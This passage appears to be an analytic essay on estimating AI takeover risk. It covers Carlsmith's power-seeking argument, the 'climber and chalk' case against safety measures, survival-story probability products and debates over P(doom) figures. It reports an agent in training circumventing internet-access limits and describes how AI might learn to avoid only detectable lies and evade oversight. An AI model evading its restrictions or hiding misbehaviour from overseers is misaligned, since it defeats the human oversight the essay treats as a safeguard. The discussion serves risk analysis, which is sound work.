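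OpenAI ended its hold on its largest planned training run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. On September 20, an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. By September 25, OpenAI had announced a broader pause that covered other training, testing and operation of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It also shelved the planned October public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

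So visible failures can make companies slow down, at least for a few weeks. The second pause also suggests that the measures OpenAI took after the first one hadn't solved the problem. Carlsmith had warned that developers can recognize a fault without correcting it. If they penalize an AI for lying, for example, they may teach it only to avoid lies that they would detect. He also expects some developers to press on because they are less worried than others or are afraid of losing to a competitor. He compares this with climate change, which is still getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s.

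Warnings should also become rarer as AI improves, because an AI that is better at predicting what people will detect will be caught less often, even if its goals are no better. In a footnote, Carlsmith considers that open misbehaviour might last only a short time or never happen at all. To see that power would be useful, an AI has to understand how people respond to its actions, and much the same understanding would help it avoid getting caught. Closing the causal gap would then raise c and make warnings rarer at about the same time.

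People may also draw the wrong lesson from an accident. *AI Survival Stories* argues that an accident is more likely to lead to a ban on developing more powerful AI if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if the developers couldn't easily have avoided it by adjusting the system. An accident that people blame on a poor causal model is less likely to meet the last condition, because the obvious response is to give the AI a better model, which would also make it better at planning.

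### The climber and the chalk

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that early failures might be so useful that preventing them does harm. They imagine a rock climber who is four feet off the ground, is certain to fall at some point, and asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be wrong to give her the chalk, because it won't prevent the fall but will let her climb higher first, so that she dies instead of breaking a few bones.

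They then make the same argument about AI:

- At some point AI will have a serious failure, such as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
- Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
- People shouldn't do things that they expect to make matters worse.

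It follows that people shouldn't take safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, and challenge anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to say which premise is false. They don't apply the argument to every precaution, since locking your front door, for example, doesn't help to develop more dangerous burglars.

A better causal model would prevent accidents that come from misunderstanding the world, so the first serious failure would involve an AI that understood the world much better.

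The argument relies heavily on the premise that failure is certain. Suppose that without a safety measure, AI fails early and kills 10,000 people. With the measure, it either never fails or fails later and kills a million. If the probability of the later failure is p, the measure leads to 1,000,000p expected deaths, so it saves lives on average only if p is below 1 percent. If these are the only two options, someone who gives the measure a 90 percent chance of success should still refuse it.

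Optimists reply that safety might improve faster than the danger grows, but Cappelen and colleagues doubt this could last. Safety measures depend on fallible regulators, programmers and switches, and each further step toward perfection is harder than the last, while causing damage requires less precision. Even if safety is usually ahead, AI might cause a disaster during a period when safety falls behind.

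But the calculation counts only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues raise this difficulty with the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. If we can save only the village, we should, even though the first attack to succeed will then be the larger one on the town. They answer that with AI, we can't be sure the later disasters will happen regardless, and that an early one might lead people to prevent them.

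The argument therefore depends on people learning from small failures. A broken leg protects the climber because it stops her climbing. If she is back on the rock face in two weeks, she will have been hurt and will still fall from higher up. OpenAI's first pause after the Hugging Face attack was closer to this quick return. Elsewhere in the paper, in reply to those who hope to learn from a larger, later failure, Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people will learn much. If people learn slowly from large failures, they will presumably learn even less from small ones.

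Another way out is to make the fall less severe. Cappelen and colleagues concede that fixing handles to the rock might be a great idea, because the climber could grab them while falling as well as while climbing. Strict limits on what an AI controls might work the same way.

The argument also fits some safety work better than other work. Improving an AI's causal model makes it more powerful as well as less accident-prone, whereas correcting its objective could make failure less likely at every level of power. Such a correction might still encourage people to build more powerful AI sooner, but that AI would have the corrected objective too.

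*AI Survival Stories* draws a more moderate conclusion. It imagines a safety technology that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the disaster is prevented, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. The paper recommends "accident leveraging", which means using accidents and near misses that do occur to win support for a ban, not deliberately letting disasters happen. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, sees a moral problem if regulators go further and keep safety rules loose in the hope of a useful accident, because they would be using the victims as a mere means. The authors reply that nothing in their proposal supports causing accidents.

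### Where the readings fit in published estimates

Carlsmith estimates the risk by multiplying the probabilities of several conditions. These are roughly that people become able to build AI with the three properties he describes, that they have strong incentives to do so, that AI that would seek power against their wishes is easier to build than AI that wouldn't, that some of it does seek power, that people fail to correct it, and that the result is an existential catastrophe. In a May 2022 note, he put the overall probability by 2070 at more than 10 percent.

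The capability reading lowers the probability of Carlsmith's first condition. The control reading enters his estimate in two places. Confusion about the objective raises the risk by making it harder to build AI that won't seek power, while confusion about the world lowers it by making it easier for people to notice and correct AI that does. Carlsmith estimates only the risk from power-seeking, so his chain of conditions doesn't include accidents and misuse. His result corresponds to cm and leaves out (1 − c)a.

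*AI Survival Stories* instead starts from four ways humanity could survive, any one of which is enough. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, people ban it. If neither happens, the goals of powerful AI might give it no reason to destroy humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable any AI that intends to (oversight). The probability of destruction is the product of the four safeguards' probabilities of failure, each conditional on the earlier ones having failed.

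If each safeguard has an even chance of working, that product is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent. Someone who gives each a 90 percent chance gets 0.01 percent, and someone who gives each a 10 percent chance gets about 66 percent. Moderate disagreements about each safeguard can therefore become enormous disagreements about the total. Cappelen and colleagues also describe a person who puts each chance somewhere between 5 and 25 percent, and say that his estimate should run from roughly 24 to 81 percent. (The lower figure seems to be a slip, since 0.75⁴ is about 32 percent.)

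It would be natural to count the capability reading as a technical plateau. Starting from even chances, raising the probability of a technical plateau to 80 percent would cut the total to 2.5 percent. If the control reading then lowered the chances of alignment and oversight to 30 percent each, the total would be

$$0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.049$$

or 4.9 percent.

But a technical plateau would have to last for the few thousand years the paper considers. Some people think language models will never learn to plan, and the paper replies that this may matter for decades but not for millennia. If the causal gap has a 10 percent chance of closing each year, the chance that it stays open for even a century is about 1 in 38,000. Pearl's critique therefore supports a plateau that long only if the gap is permanent, and he doesn't think it is.

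Vredenburgh doubts that a technical plateau would be enough. She draws on Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between risks that happen all at once and risks that accumulate. In a financial crisis, no single bank can bring down the economy, but years of falling reserves leave the banks so fragile that one shock does. Widespread use of fairly weak AI might make governments, armies and companies fragile in the same way. These risks also produce few warnings, because the system seems able to absorb shocks until it reaches a tipping point. This is a reason not to set *a* close to zero in the formula. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that if weak AI did destroy humanity over hundreds of years, they wouldn't call it a technical plateau, since the AI would have been powerful enough. Their reply preserves the definition, but it also means evidence that AI can't take over isn't yet evidence of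 a technical plateau.

The philosopher Leonard Dung argues that the two methods err in opposite directions. A list of routes to survival tends to overestimate the risk because it will probably omit some routes. He suggests that one of these is a world with many powerful AIs that hold each other back. A list of routes to destruction will also omit some, so it tends to underestimate the risk. Dung recommends using the survival list for an upper bound and the destruction list for a lower bound. If the lower bound is above the upper one, at least one of the estimates is wrong. Cappelen and his co-authors accept in principle that their estimate is an upper bound, but they doubt that it is much too high. They compare it with estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons he might not. The list may be incomplete, but people seldom stay at home for a reason that nobody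 could have thought of. The comparison is slightly optimistic, because people have long experience of parties and no comparable experience of powerful AI.

### Steps that depend on each other

Neither method requires the steps to be independent, because each probability is supposed to take the earlier steps into account. People may forget to do this. Carlsmith warns that people can find it hard to imagine believing the earlier premises, and may then treat the premises as less correlated than they are.

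The causal gap is a good example, because closing it would affect several steps at once. Suppose someone estimates how likely people are to catch an AI that is plotting against them. Thinking of today's agents, which often misjudge people, he says 50 percent. But the question arises only if AI has become extremely powerful. Such an AI probably understands its overseers well, so the right answer might be 20 percent. If each of the other three safeguards has a 50 percent chance of working, that change raises the probability of destruction from 6.25 to 10 percent. We should likewise estimate m for an AI that could take over, rather than for the ones we have now.

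Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that relationships between the safeguards make doom more likely than it might first seem, even for someone who has no reason to favour one outcome over another. *AI Survival Stories* describes the challenges facing its four stories as "structurally independent", but later acknowledges that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap.

The number of steps can also bias the answer. People are often reluctant to give a premise a probability close to 1, so a longer argument tends to produce a lower total. If someone gives every premise 80 percent, the total is 26 percent with six premises and 11 percent with ten. But Carlsmith notes that using very few premises can hide how many things have to go wrong. The formula with c, m and a has this problem because m covers everything between an AI that could take over and one that does.

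### Whether to use numbers at all

Harris told Pearl that he was alarmed to hear people who run AI companies put the risk of AI destroying humanity at something like 20 percent and carry on as fast as possible. Pearl said that whoever gives a figure like 20 or 5 percent is "just talking", because no technical instrument can predict whether people will be able to control such an AI. Harris compared this with the Manhattan Project, whose physicists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that the probability was tiny. They could do this because they had a theory of nuclear reactions, but nobody has a comparable theory of what a powerful AI will do.

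Others agree that the numbers are poorly grounded. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that P(doom) has no standard method of calculation and that people use the term for outcomes ranging from extinction to the collapse of civilization. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists experts' guesses from zero (LeCun) to almost 100 percent (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy), and makes no prediction of its own. Grossi adds that we are uncertain about which outcomes and options exist, as well as how likely each one is, which matters because a formula can't assign a probability to a route that nobody has thought of.

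*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after its launch in 1986. Engineers had warned against launching, and they had no large statistical trials to draw on either. Risk managers often have to get rough probabilities from expert judgement, and they have no alternative when doing nothing is itself one of the options. OpenAI is in this position when it decides whether to resume training, because either choice will depend on some view of the risk, even if nobody writes it down.

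Carlsmith says his numbers should be "held very lightly". He gives them because a phrase like "significant risk" would make it harder to tell what he believes and where someone else disagrees.

Pearl's objection also counts against an estimate of zero, since no instrument can show that people *will* be able to control AI. He thinks nobody can know m, but he does take a position on c. He told Harris that there is no theoretical impediment to creating a dominating species, which commits him to a value of c well above zero in the long run.

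One way to respect his point is to use ranges. If c is between 0.1 and 0.3, m between 0.05 and 0.20, and a between 0.005 and 0.03, the total is about 1 to 8 percent. This range is too wide to settle an argument between Pearl and a company executive, but an airline or a drug company would probably not be allowed to ignore even a 1 percent risk on this scale.

The formula can also be useful to someone who doesn't trust the total. In the example where the critique lowered the estimate from 5.5 to 3.6 percent, the share of the risk from accidents and other routes that don't involve a takeover rose from 9 to 44 percent. Someone who accepts the critique should therefore put more effort into limiting what unreliable AI controls, even if their overall estimate hardly changes.
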